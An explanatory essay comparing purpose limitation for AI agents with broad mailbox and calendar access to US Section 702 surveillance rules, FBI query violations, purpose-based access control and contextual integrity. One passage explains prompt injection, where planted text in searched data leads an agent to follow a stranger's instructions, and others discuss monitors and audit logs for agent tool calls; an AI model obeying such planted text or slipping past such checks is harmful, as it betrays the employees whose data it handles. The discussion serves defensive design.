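# Purpose limitation for AI agents with broad data access, judged against intelligence minimization rules

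## Two systems with wide access and narrow purposes

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools that read data or act on it. Suppose a firm has connected such an agent to all of its mail, calendars and shared files, and an employee asks it to schedule a meeting with a client and two colleagues. The task requires only a few calendars and perhaps a line in an old email where the client mentions preferring mornings. Purpose limitation is the rule that whoever holds data may use it only for its stated purposes. This agent is a hard case for the rule because it can read far more than any one of its tasks requires.

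The model only produces text. To get outside information, it writes a structured request, known as a tool call, such as a search of the mailbox for the client's name. A surrounding program runs the search and adds the results to the context window, the text the model can take into account at one time. The model then writes its next request based on everything in that window. Here the search might return a long thread in which the client agrees to any morning and disputes an invoice, and one of the colleagues says Thursday is impossible because of a hospital appointment. The assistant needs only the two facts about availability, but its context window now also contains the invoice dispute and the hospital appointment, and either may appear in the invitation it drafts.

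Firms grant such broad access because nobody can tell beforehand which message will contain the answer. An assistant that could read only calendars would miss the client's preference, and an employee who had to pick out the relevant threads for it would already have done most of the work. Permissions also take effort to set and revise, so it is easier to let the agent open whatever the employee can open.

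US intelligence agencies make the same argument about a much larger store. Section 702, a 2008 US law that lapsed in June 2026, allowed surveillance of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. In *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, a booklet arguing for the law's renewal, the agencies report that 63 percent of the articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2025 contained Section 702 material. The figure does not show how many of those articles could not have been written without that material, but it helps explain why the agencies defend wide access and why so much of the regulation concerns what they do with the data after collecting it.

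### Three rules with similar names

The usual definition of purpose limitation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 5(1)(b) requires organizations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids later processing that is incompatible with them. Article 5(1)(c) adds data minimization, which requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. In the meeting example, purpose limitation would stop the firm from using the hospital appointment to judge the colleague's reliability. Data minimization applies earlier, to whether the assistant needed to open the whole thread.

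In US surveillance law, minimization refers to procedures that limit the acquisition, retention and sharing of information about US persons, meaning broadly US citizens, permanent residents and US organizations. The procedures exist to protect US persons, although a 2022 executive order brought the retention and sharing rules for foreigners roughly into line with those for Americans. Minimization also permits a change of purpose that a strict purpose limitation would rule out. The procedures must let agencies keep and share an American's information for law enforcement if it is evidence of a crime, even though the agencies collected it for foreign intelligence, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026).

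The closest thing to purpose limitation in Section 702 is a set of querying procedures, which govern searches of data the agencies already hold. Until 2018, ten years into the program, Congress did not require agencies to write these rules separately from those for collecting, keeping and sharing data.

### From certification to deletion

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 generally required the government to show a court probable cause for each target. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration collected communications outside that framework, and the practice became public in 2005. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) traces the compromise that followed, first in a temporary law in 2007 and then in Section 702 in 2008. Under the compromise, a court would approve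 the program's rules once a year, and the agencies would choose the individual targets.

The yearly cycle starts when the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) certifications that name the categories of intelligence they want to collect. The four current categories are foreign governments and related entities, counterterrorism, weapons proliferation, and international narcotics trafficking. These are so broad that a rule that only limited use to "foreign governments and related entities" would restrain an analyst about as much as "office work" would restrain the assistant. Most of the narrowing therefore has to come from the targeting, querying and minimization procedures that accompany each certification. The FISC checks these procedures against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches,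 and can approve them for up to a year or order the government to fix them.

The National Security Agency (NSA) then selects particular people as targets by their email addresses or phone numbers, and three trained analysts review each proposal. A target must be a foreigner whom the agency reasonably believes to be abroad and who is likely to hold or communicate intelligence in a certified category. The law also prohibits reverse targeting, in which an agency picks a foreigner as a pretext for reading the communications of someone in the United States. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the Director of National Intelligence's office estimated 349,823 targets in 2025.

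The government sends written directives to US communication providers, which must hand over the targets' communications or challenge the directive in court. Only the NSA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) collect these communications. When an American writes to a target, the agencies receive that message too, and they call this incidental collection. The agencies state in their booklet that they have been unable to devise an accurate and repeatable estimate of how much of it occurs.

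Incoming communications are stored unminimized, meaning that the protective procedures have not yet been applied to them. The NSA, the FBI, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Counterterrorism Center can each see some of this data, but their shares differ greatly. Generally only the NSA and the CIA receive unminimized material from the narcotics certification. The FBI sees only what relates to a national security investigation that it has already opened on a factual basis. In 2025 that was about 3 percent of targets, or more than 10,000 people's accounts based on the total above.

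An analyst then runs a query, which searches the stored data for a term such as a name or an email address. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* compares this to using an internet search engine. The query must pass a three-part test of purpose, factual justification and design, and the system must keep a record of every US person term. The agencies hold that a query needs no warrant, mainly because it collects nothing new. Their critics answer that the query is when the government searches for a particular American.

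Minimization and sharing overlap in practice. When an analyst finds something useful and writes a report, the procedures generally require the analyst to leave out an American's identity unless a reader needs it to understand the intelligence or assess its importance. Analysts usually mask the name by replacing it with a phrase such as "named U.S. person #1". Finally, the agencies must delete unminimized data after a set period, whatever the nationality of the people in it.

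### Who watches the searches

The FISC reviews the whole program once a year and receives reports of individual violations throughout the year, even queries that broke the rules because of a typing error. Since 2024, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) has required the court to hear from at least one amicus curiae, an outside adviser who can argue against the government's position. The act also renewed Section 702 for two years and tightened the rules for FBI queries.

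The Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD) does most of the day-to-day checking. Together with the Director of National Intelligence's office, the department reviews each agency that holds unminimized data at least every two months. It examines every targeting decision and must audit, within 180 days, every FBI query that uses a US person term. The opening of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) records that NSD also files the government's yearly request for the court to let the program continue, an awkward role for the office that finds the FBI's mistakes.

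Each agency also has an inspector general, who provides more distant oversight. The Justice Department's inspector general published a review of the FBI's querying in October 2025. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, published findings on the program in 2014, 2023 and April 2026. The 2026 document needs some care because the board lacked a quorum and did not vote on it, and it lists only one board member. The board's staff judged that the 2024 reforms "appear to be working" but added that the data were too recent for a full assessment.

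### A repealed law that still operates

Congress has always given Section 702 an expiry date and has used the renewals to change the rules. RISAA set the date at April 20, 2026, and a later law moved it to June 12. The Senate failed to extend it again on June 5, when seven Republicans joined the Democrats in a procedural vote (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). Six days later the House failed to pass a short-term extension (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). Democrats had turned against renewal after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, to oversee the intelligence agencies (CBS News, *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*, 2026). The automatic repeal took effect on June 12.

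Collection continued after the lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that, under the transition rules, any order or directive already in force lasts until its own expiry date. The FISC reportedly approved a one-year certification in March 2026, shortly before the lapse. Providers must still comply and remain protected from lawsuits, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. The FISC set a precedent in 2008, when it decided that directives under the temporary 2007 law had survived that law's expiry. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives March 17, 2027 as the last day of the current orders. After that, without a new law, the government would generally need a court order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its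 agent, which seems unworkable for anything like 350,000 targets.

The opinion behind the March approval is still secret. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, reported in late September that the legal deadline for declassifying it had passed almost two weeks earlier. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accuses the administration of breaking the law to conceal misconduct. EPIC, a privacy group, has sued for the document, which it says describes "major compliance problems", but the public cannot check that description yet. The secret opinion matters because the favorable assessments of the 2024 reforms rest on earlier evidence. The oversight board's staff, for instance, reviewed the procedures that the court approved in 2025.

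Congress is divided over whether to attach renewal of Section 702 to the yearly defense authorization bill, which nearly always passes. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, has described that plan. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants renewal before January. His party won both chambers in the November midterms, and he expects the new Congress to pass "a very different 702". Congress is also divided over whether officials should need a warrant to search for Americans' communications. One bill would add that requirement, and another would extend the law unchanged. Senator Ron Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation and more than 25 other groups wrote to Congress on November 12 against using the defense bill.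 The Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA's director have also written, warning that delay would put lives at risk. As of November 18, negotiators had not decided whether the defense bill would include Section 702, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, published on December 4, reports no later decision.

### Where the two systems match

Most parts of the intelligence system have a counterpart in an office assistant, as the table below shows, but the court and the expiry date do not. The monitor in the last row is a program or a person that checks the agent's tool calls and flags those that look wrong.

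| Part | Section 702 | Office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data store | Repository of unminimized communications | Mailbox, calendars and file store |
| Stated purpose | Certified category, plus the reason for the query | The employee's request, plus the firm's settings |
| Request for data | Query | Tool call |
| Who makes the request | Analyst | Agent |
| What comes out | Intelligence report, with names masked | Message, calendar entry or document |
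| Removal | Deletion after a set period | Clearing of the context window and stored logs |
| Who checks | NSD | Monitor |

The plainest difference between the two systems is scale. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board counted 7,413 US person queries by the FBI in 2025, or about twenty a day, which is few enough for lawyers to read every one. If 1,000 people at a firm each gave the assistant five tasks a day, and each task took ten tool calls, the assistant would make 50,000 calls a day. People could read only a small sample of those. Software would have to check the rest, and it would make some errors.

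An agent may also follow instructions contained in the data it searches. An analyst who reads "forward this file to the address below" in an intercepted email does not obey it. But a language model receives the employee's request and the contents of the mailbox as text in the same context window, so it may follow a stranger's sentence as if the employee had written it. Planting text to cause this is called prompt injection. Foreign targets can lie to an analyst, but they cannot give the analyst a new assignment by sending an email. The Section 702 procedures rest on that assumption, which designers of agents cannot make.

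An agent's use of data should be easier to record than a human analyst's. The FBI's systems log the query, but much of what an analyst reads, remembers and later mentions to a colleague leaves no trace. The program that runs an agent can save every tool call, every document returned and the full context window at each step. It is less clear how much this helps an auditor, because the log shows what information the model had but does not directly show which parts shaped the answer. The log is also a second copy of the firm's mail, which somebody could search for their own purposes.

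FBI personnel who break the query rules also face escalating sanctions, and compliance counts in the annual reviews that affect field office leaders' bonuses and promotions. Officials told the oversight board's staff that fear of professional reprisal was one reason queries fell, and the staff worried that useful searches were going undone. An AI agent has no bonus or promotion to lose. A developer can retrain or withdraw the model, and a firm can discipline the employee who set it up, but the penalty then falls on people who did not run the search and may not have known about it.

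## How a purpose is written so that compliance can be judged

No one can block or punish a search for breaking a purpose rule without a way to tell that it did. Broad phrases such as "foreign intelligence" or "office work" are little help because an analyst or an assistant can fit almost any search under them. The FBI has spent years trying to turn "foreign intelligence" into a test that two people would apply in the same way, and the court record shows in some detail where people disagreed about how to read it.

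### The FBI's three-part test

The FBI's *Querying Procedures Used by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2024) require every query of unminimized Section 702 data to be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence information. To meet that standard, the person searching must have the purpose of retrieving such information and a specific factual basis for expecting to find it. The search must also be reasonably tailored to avoid retrieving other information unnecessarily. The standard does not apply to listed housekeeping tasks, such as testing the system or complying with a court order.

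Suppose a foreign intelligence officer is a Section 702 target, and in one intercepted message he tells a colleague that an American turbine engineer has agreed to meet him. An FBI agent investigating the officer might run any of these searches:

| Condition | A query that passes | A query that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized purpose | The engineer's email address, to learn what the officer wants from him | The same address, because the engineer is dating the agent's sister |
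| Specific factual basis | The engineer's address, because the officer's message mentions him | The addresses of all 400 people at his firm, in case something turns up |
| Reasonable design | The engineer's full email address | His surname, Miller, which returns messages about every other Miller |

An auditor can judge the search for "Miller" from the search term and the results. They can judge the search of the whole firm by asking what the agent knew at the time. The search about the sister's boyfriend is harder to catch. It uses the same term as the legitimate search and returns the same messages, so the auditor has to work out why the agent ran it.

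### How two offices read one phrase

For years, until at least 2021, the FBI's written rule for Section 702 said only that a query must be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. Government lawyers told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that this phrase had three elements, but the court's *Order in Response to Querying Violations* (2021) pointed out that the FBI's procedures did not include them.

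Audits by the Justice Department's National Security Division found no significant problems in the program's first years, then a rising number of noncompliant queries from about 2016, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025). In these queries, FBI staff often used a single justification to vet a whole group of people for derogatory information. In March 2017, against the advice of its general counsel's office, the FBI searched for 70,000 identifiers linked to people with access to its buildings and computer systems, according to the Brennan Center's *How the FBI Violated the Privacy Rights of Tens of Thousands* (2019).

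In an October ruling, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2018) held that the FBI's procedures, as its staff carried them out, violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. It found that a "lack of a common understanding" between the FBI and NSD about when a query meets the standard had contributed to the improper searches.

Part of the dispute was about what counts as one query. The government argued that a batch of searches could meet the standard as a whole even if no single search would. On that theory, if the FBI knew that someone at a company was planning a crime but not who, it could search for every employee. The Brennan Center objects that this theory has no limit, since a larger group is always more likely to contain a hit. The court accepted that such a search might be reasonable in the abstract, but doubted that it satisfied a rule that applied to "each query".

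Designers of AI agents face the same choice. An assistant looking for a client's preferred meeting time may open forty email threads, each of which is unlikely to mention it. A rule that judged every tool call alone would forbid much of this ordinary searching, but judging only the whole task could allow the assistant to read the entire mailbox.

The two offices could disagree widely about which searches met the standard. In August 2019 the FBI searched Section 702 data for about 16,000 people. NSD judged that the searches met the standard for only seven of them, who had ties to an investigation, while the FBI maintained that all 16,000 did. Two years later the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court wrote that the FBI still held to an "unreasonably lenient interpretation" of the standard. Most of the court's examples involved data collected under other parts of FISA, where the government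 had described the standard as practically equivalent. Part of the FBI had regularly searched for people named in homicide reports, including the victims. The FBI defended the searches for victims by arguing that a homicide victim is connected with a crime. It made a similar argument for a batch search of 133 people arrested around the protests of June 2020.

The FBI considered it enough that the person had something to do with a crime. NSD asked whether this particular store of communications was likely to contain evidence about the crime, and a homicide victim's name gives no reason to think so. NSD's test is much better for a purpose rule because it connects the search to the data. The FBI's test would let an office assistant search the mailbox for anyone who had ever attended a meeting.

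The FBI also defended the protest searches by citing intelligence that the person who ran them had not relied on. The 2024 wording makes that defense harder because it requires the person conducting the query to have the factual basis. This requirement matters for an agent too, because a language model can easily produce a plausible reason for a search after running it.

The court ordered the government to write out the full standard or explain why it could not. It also warned that other fixes would have limited effect while the misreading lasted. Requiring staff to opt in to searching FISA data would stop accidental searches but not deliberate ones, and requiring lawyers' approval would not help if the lawyers made the same mistake.

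The FBI and the Justice Department then revised the text, issued guidance with examples of proper and improper queries, and required annual training. The results look good. Rebecca Richards, head of the civil liberties office under the Director of National Intelligence, told reporters that she no longer believed there was a lack of common understanding, according to The Record. The Justice Department's inspector general found that most violations in the year after the 2024 reforms were administrative mistakes such as typing errors.

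It is hard to know how much of this is due to better wording, because the FBI also changed its search software, added approvals and ran far fewer queries over the same period. The inspector general also relied on NSD's judgments about individual queries, so the figures measure how well the FBI follows NSD's reading. NSD told the court in 2021 that its future reports of violations would leave out any FBI dissent, so the absence of dissent in those reports is weak evidence that the FBI agreed.

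### Banning one purpose

Until 2024 the FBI was the only one of the four agencies with access to Section 702 data that could also search it for evidence of ordinary crimes. In 2018 Congress required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of such a search if it used a US person term, had no intelligence purpose, and was part of a criminal investigation unrelated to national security. No order was needed if somebody's life or safety was at risk. By September 2021 the government had never applied for such an order, though it had reported several violations of the requirement.

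For March to May 2021, the FBI reported more than two million queries about Americans and presumed Americans, none with a purely criminal purpose. Its records had marked 14 queries that way, but on review the FBI decided that none of them counted. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court wrote that this "strains credulity". It blamed both the FBI's broad idea of foreign intelligence and the design of the search form, which treated every query as an intelligence query unless the user changed the default. The emptywheel blog post *FBI Rewrote the Backdoor Search Query Requirement* quotes a filing in which the government recalled telling the court in December 2015 that the FBI had no automated way to track whether a query sought intelligence, evidence of a crime or both.

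RISAA replaced the court order with a ban on queries by FBI personnel that are "solely designed to find and extract evidence of criminal activity", whether or not they concern an American. The ban exempts queries about threats to life or of serious bodily harm, and queries for material that the government must preserve or hand over in litigation.

A search system can enforce the ban directly only when the user admits to the banned purpose. If an agent falsely marks a crime-only query as foreign intelligence, the software has no ground for refusing it, and a supervisor or auditor has to notice that the stated reason is false. The word "solely" also allows searches with mixed motives. An agent who only wants to prove that the turbine engineer took bribes from a supplier may not search for him. If the agent also suspects that the foreign officer arranged the bribes, the search has an intelligence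 purpose and the ban does not apply.

Even so, the ban improved the standard. When evidence of a crime was a permitted purpose, the FBI could defend a search for a homicide victim by citing the homicide. Now it has to connect the victim to foreign intelligence, which is a narrower claim for NSD to test. The FBI also offered intelligence arguments in the homicide and protest cases, so the change shortens such disputes but doesn't eliminate them.

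### Purposes as labels on data

Computer scientists have tried to make purposes precise enough for a program to check. In 2005 Byun, Bertino and Li proposed purpose-based access control, in which an organization arranges its purposes in a tree, from general to specific. In a small firm, "client service" might divide into "scheduling" and "billing", and "billing" into "invoicing" and "debt collection".

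Each piece of data carries a set of permitted purposes and a set of prohibited ones. A request passes if its purpose is a permitted purpose or lies below one in the tree, and if it is not a prohibited purpose or anything above or below one. Suppose a client's phone number has "client service" as its permitted purpose and "debt collection" as its prohibited one. The system would then treat requests as follows:

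- Scheduling passes, because it lies below client service.
- Marketing fails, because it lies outside client service.
- Debt collection fails, because the label prohibits it.
- Billing also fails, because billing includes debt collection, and a program that released the number for billing in general could not rule that out.

A program can apply these rules quickly and without interpretation, provided that it has the true purpose of the request. It usually infers the purpose from the user's job. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, object that this method does not explain which purposes belong to which role, and that a person in the right role can still use the data for something else. If a hospital lets every doctor open every record to save time in emergencies, the label "treatment" cannot distinguish a doctor treating a patient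 from a doctor reading about a neighbor.

Later designs refined the labels. *PuRBAC*, for instance, assigns permissions to roles according to purpose and attaches conditions and obligations to them. But *Modelling and Enforcing Purpose in Privacy Policies* (2013) argued that the literature had mostly treated purposes as "opaque labels with little or no semantics". Such labels can still keep an office assistant that is running as "scheduling" out of the payroll folder. Inside the mailbox, though, the assistant opens both the client's preference for mornings and the colleague's hospital appointment under the same label.

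### Purpose as part of a plan

Tschantz and colleagues base the missing definition on planning. An action is for a purpose if the actor chooses it while planning to achieve that purpose, even if the action fails. A doctor who orders a test to make a diagnosis has ordered it for that purpose even if the test shows nothing. The FBI's standard is consistent with this because compliance depends on what a query was likely to retrieve. An empty result therefore doesn't make a query a violation, nor does a useful result excuse a query that was unlikely to produce one.

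The formal version uses a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function *t* for the probability of each next state, a reward function *r*, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Each purpose has its own reward function, which measures how much an action in a given state serves that purpose. A strategy σ picks one action for every state. Its value from state *q* is

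V(σ, q) = r(q, σ(q)) + γ · Σ t(q, σ(q))(q′) · V(σ, q′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states q′. Someone planning only for a given purpose would follow a strategy with the highest possible value under that purpose's reward function.

Some pointless actions don't make the result any worse. A doctor who has already made the diagnosis could forward the patient's record to a friend without lowering the value of the treatment plan. Tschantz and colleagues therefore also exclude strategies with redundant actions, meaning actions the actor could leave out and still do as well. They considered requiring each action to be necessary but rejected the idea. If two specialists could each make the diagnosis, it isn't necessary to send the record to either one in particular, but the doctor still has to send it to one of them.

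Their main example is a doctor who takes an X-ray at a hospital and may send it to a private practice that he owns. The hospital allows this only for treatment. The X-ray is clear enough for an immediate diagnosis with probability 0.9. Otherwise he has to send it away, and the practice's test then succeeds with probability 0.8. A diagnosis is worth 12 units of treatment, and each useful referral earns him 9 units of profit. With a discount factor of 0.9, his choices after taking the X-ray have these values:

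| X-ray | Choice | Value for treatment | Value for profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Diagnose at once | 12 | 0 |
| Clear | Send it, then diagnose | 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 | 9 |
| Unclear | Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Unclear | Send it, then diagnose if possible | 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 | 9 |

If the log shows that the doctor sent a clear X-ray, the auditor has found a violation, because a doctor planning only for treatment would have made the diagnosis at once. If the X-ray was unclear, the auditor can't tell whether he sent it for treatment or for profit, because sending it is the best choice for both. A greedy doctor and a conscientious one would do exactly the same thing, so more detailed logging would not help.

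An audit under this definition can therefore prove that someone broke an "only for treatment" rule, but almost never that someone obeyed it. With a "not for profit" rule, an auditor can clear a doctor whose actions fit no profitable plan, but cannot prove a violation if the actions fit a plan for another purpose as well as a profitable one. Tschantz and colleagues conclude that an organization may do better to remove the conflict of interest, for example by forbidding doctors to refer patients to their own practices. The organization then uses the purpose to write simpler rules that an auditor can check. The FBI's special approvals for searches about politicians and journalists are similar, because they depend on who the search is about, which is easier to establish than why the agent wanted it.

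Compliance is also hard to judge when an action has more than one purpose. Tschantz and colleagues imagine a traveler from Philadelphia with a business meeting in New York and a lecture in Washington. He could drive to either, but he can attend both only by flying. The lecture's organizers could argue that his flight to Washington was not for the lecture, because without the business meeting he would have driven. His employer could answer that a flight to Washington is no use for a meeting in New York. Asking whether someone would have acted without a particular purpose gives each side a reason not to pay here, even though it seems like a natural way to apply the word "solely" in the crime-only ban. Tschantz and colleagues left the problem open.

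To apply the model to an office agent, someone would also have to write down the states and rewards for "schedule a meeting", which is far harder than doing so for one X-ray. The model would also flag honest mistakes, because people rarely plan perfectly, and a language model that opens an irrelevant thread may just be searching badly.

The same approach does suggest a test for information that an agent has already read. In *Formalizing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing describe a website that has promised not to use visitors' gender for marketing. It can show an advertisement that works best on women, one that works best on men, or a compromise. A site that did not know the visitor's gender would show the compromise, so an auditor who sees either of the others has found a violation. A firm could test its assistant directly by changing the hospital appointment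 in the colleague's email to a dental one at the same hour, running the task again, and checking whether the invitation changes. The firm would need many repetitions because a model's output varies from run to run, but nobody can run this test on a human analyst.

### Judging the flow instead of the motive

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity avoids much of the difficulty with motives. Under this theory, a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. Five parameters describe the flow: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which the sender passes it to the recipient).

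In the meeting example, the colleague is both the sender and the subject, the recipient is the employee arranging the meeting, and the information is about health. The transmission principle is something like "in confidence, to explain why Thursday is impossible". If the assistant writes "Thursday is out because of a hospital appointment" in the invitation, it sends the health information to the client, who was not part of that arrangement. The flow is improper even though the assistant's only aim was to schedule the meeting. Writing "Unavailable on Thursday" would have changed the type of information and caused no problem.

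This makes the theory a good fit for software, because a program can observe the recipient and often the type of information. Researchers have also used the parameters to test language models. The theory is weaker where people disagree about the norm or none has formed yet. For example, office workers have long-standing expectations about what a colleague may repeat, but few about what an assistant with access to everyone's mail may combine.

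Purpose is also part of the transmission principle, since many privacy rules allow a flow only for a reason such as treatment. *Privacy through Accountability* describes a logic based on contextual integrity and its use in formalizing the whole privacy rule for US health data. The paper's program automatically checks some conditions, such as those about timing, against audit logs, and leaves conditions about purposes and beliefs for someone to check by other means. A similar division seems sensible for agents. A program could check who receives what, and people could judge the cases that depend on purpose.

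### The European test for a new purpose

The GDPR requires an organization to specify its purpose before it collects data. In a 2013 opinion, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that phrases such as "marketing purposes" or "improving users' experience" are usually too vague without more detail. "Letting an AI agent help our staff" would presumably fail for the same reason. In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which applies a very similar law, listed among the risks that purposes may be set too broadly so as to allow for open-ended tasks.

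European law sometimes lets an organization use personal data for a new purpose. Under Article 6(4), if the organization has neither consent nor a specific law behind the new use, it must consider whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one. It has to take into account any link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption. Sensitive data, such as health data, counts against the new use.

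If a firm holds the client's emails to deal with the client, using them to find a convenient meeting time is closely linked to that purpose, and the client would expect it. Using the colleague's email about the hospital to assess his reliability has almost no link to arranging a meeting. It also involves health data and could damage his career. Four of the five factors therefore weigh against that use, and encrypting the file would not be enough to justify it.

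Those cases are easy, but the article assigns no weights to its factors, so two careful lawyers could disagree about a use that falls between them, much as the FBI and NSD disagreed about "reasonably likely". An organization can accept this uncertainty when it assesses a new kind of processing once, in advance, and writes down its reasoning. It could not repeat that assessment for 50,000 tool calls a day. The compatibility test is therefore best suited to deciding which tasks a firm may give its agent, with a more mechanical rule to govern individual calls.

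### Is a request precise enough to be a purpose?

One objection to treating the user's request as the purpose is that requests are too vague to limit what an assistant does. People write "sort out Monday" or "what do I need to know about this client?", and an auditor who had only that request could hardly call any search of the mailbox improper.

The usual reply is that a program can derive a more exact policy from the request before the agent starts work. For the meeting, the policy might allow the assistant to read three calendars, search for recent messages from the client about meeting times, and send one invitation to three named people. Anyone can check a tool call against that list. The program can also write the policy without reading the mailbox, so text a stranger has planted there cannot widen the agent's permissions. Several designs now generate a policy for each task this way.

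The FBI's experience partly supports this reply. Much of the trouble before 2021 came from leaving a short phrase to be interpreted separately thousands of times, and matters improved after the government wrote out the conditions and supplied examples. But somebody still had to decide that the FBI's reading was wrong. A program that derives a policy from a request also chooses one reading of it, and may choose badly. If the policy for "schedule a meeting" allows access only to calendars, the assistant will miss the client's preference for mornings. A policy that allows the assistant to read anything relevant is as vague as the request.

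A derived policy also cannot reveal an employee's real purpose. A manager who suspects a colleague of being ill could ask the assistant to find out why the colleague is never free on Thursdays, and describe this as scheduling. Every tool call might fit the policy. The problem is the same as with the doctor's unclear X-ray, with the employee in the doctor's place. Here a firm would do better to keep health information out of the answer, whoever asks.

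The objection holds for requests with no natural limit. "Check my mail for anything I should worry about" is close to the FBI's searches for derogatory information. Staff ran those searches with no particular reason to expect a result, and any result would have served. A program can derive a policy from such a request only by inventing limits that the employee never mentioned. The assistant would do better to ask a question first, such as which client or which month, although people who get too many questions will stop reading them.

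For more ordinary requests, a firm can test the wording by giving two reviewers the same hundred requests, with the derived policies and resulting tool calls, and asking each separately which calls were improper. If they mostly agree, the purposes are clear enough to enforce, however casually the employees phrased them. If one reviewer accepts 16,000 searches and the other accepts seven, the firm should rewrite the policies before it builds anything that relies on them.

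## What counts as access when software does the reading

Both reviewers in that test would work from a list of tool calls, so somebody has to decide beforehand what belongs on the list. Surveillance law depends on a similar decision, because its rules about purpose, reasons and approval apply to a defined act, such as accessing an archive or running a query. Software can often deliver the same information through an act nobody thought to include in the definition. The public record contains two clear US cases of this, and press reports describe a third.

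### The alert list of 2009

From 2006 the NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk under orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The records contained numbers, times and durations, but not what people said. Analysts could access the archive only with a phone number for which they had a reasonable, articulable suspicion of a link to particular terrorist groups.

The NSA also kept an alert list of phone numbers and other identifiers that interested its counterterrorism staff. Every day a program compared the list with new records from the phone companies and alerted analysts to any match. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that most of the list had never met the suspicion standard. Of the 17,835 identifiers on it, only 1,935 had approval.

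The NSA explained that some of its staff had thought the court's restriction covered only archived data. The program checked records as they came in, before they reached the database that analysts searched, so under this interpretation nobody had accessed the archive. Judge Reggie Walton rejected the argument in an order of March 2, 2009. He saw no reason why the suspicion rule should depend on whether the NSA had already filed a record in a particular database. An analyst learned from an alert that a listed number had been in contact with another phone, which a search of the archive would have shown a little later.

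The government had also repeatedly told the court that the list held only approved numbers. The NSA later said no single person had fully understood the system's technical design. Walton wrote that the government had broken the rules so often that this part of the program "has never functioned effectively". For the next six months, the NSA generally needed the court's permission for each number it wanted to search.

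An assistant that watches a mailbox for "anything urgent" works much like the alert list. It compares each incoming message with a standing instruction, without anyone typing a search. A rule that covered only searches of stored mail would not apply to it.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) describes an NSA system that automatically searched Section 702 data for identifiers the agency had selected under Executive Order 12333. The executive order governs surveillance outside FISA and defines foreign intelligence more broadly than FISA does. The government argued that internal policies kept the selections within FISA's narrower definition, and that suspending the automatic searches would "significantly degrade" its reporting. The court did not think the evidence fully supported the first claim, and it ordered the government to explain further.

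### The FBI's participants filter

The FBI's main system for Section 702 data had an advanced filter. A user could select a case file, or a phone number or email address under surveillance, and then choose from a list of "participants" who had been in contact with the target. The system showed the chosen person's communications with the target. At least in the menu version, it also showed how often each participant appeared.

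An FBI agent looking at the foreign officer's messages could therefore click on the turbine engineer's name in the filter and read only the engineer's messages, without giving a written reason or getting a lawyer's approval. The system would have required both if the agent had typed the engineer's address into the search box and marked it as an American's.

NSD learned of the filter in August 2024. Its lawyers have no access to the system, but they sometimes watch FBI staff use it during reviews and training sessions and have found other problems that way. They notified the court and spent several months deciding whether the filter ran queries or only sorted the results of earlier ones.

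NSD concluded that each selection was a new query because the system searched the raw data again with the participant's account as a search term. The statute defines a query as the use of one or more terms to retrieve the contents of stored communications or information about them. Just Security, a legal website, argues that the filter so plainly met this definition that NSD should not have needed months to decide.

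The FBI had not classed these selections as queries, so it had not built the system to record them, and NSD could not check past uses one by one. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, NSD assessed that if the original query was proper, "most, but not necessarily all" of the filtered queries probably were too, because the filter could only narrow the results.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the filter reduces the number of messages on the screen but turns a search about a foreigner into a search about an American. Suppose the officer also writes to an American dentist about a toothache. The FBI has good reason to read the officer's messages, but not to pull out the dentist's. NSD also recognized that some uses might have involved politicians, journalists or purely criminal evidence, although it found no sign of any.

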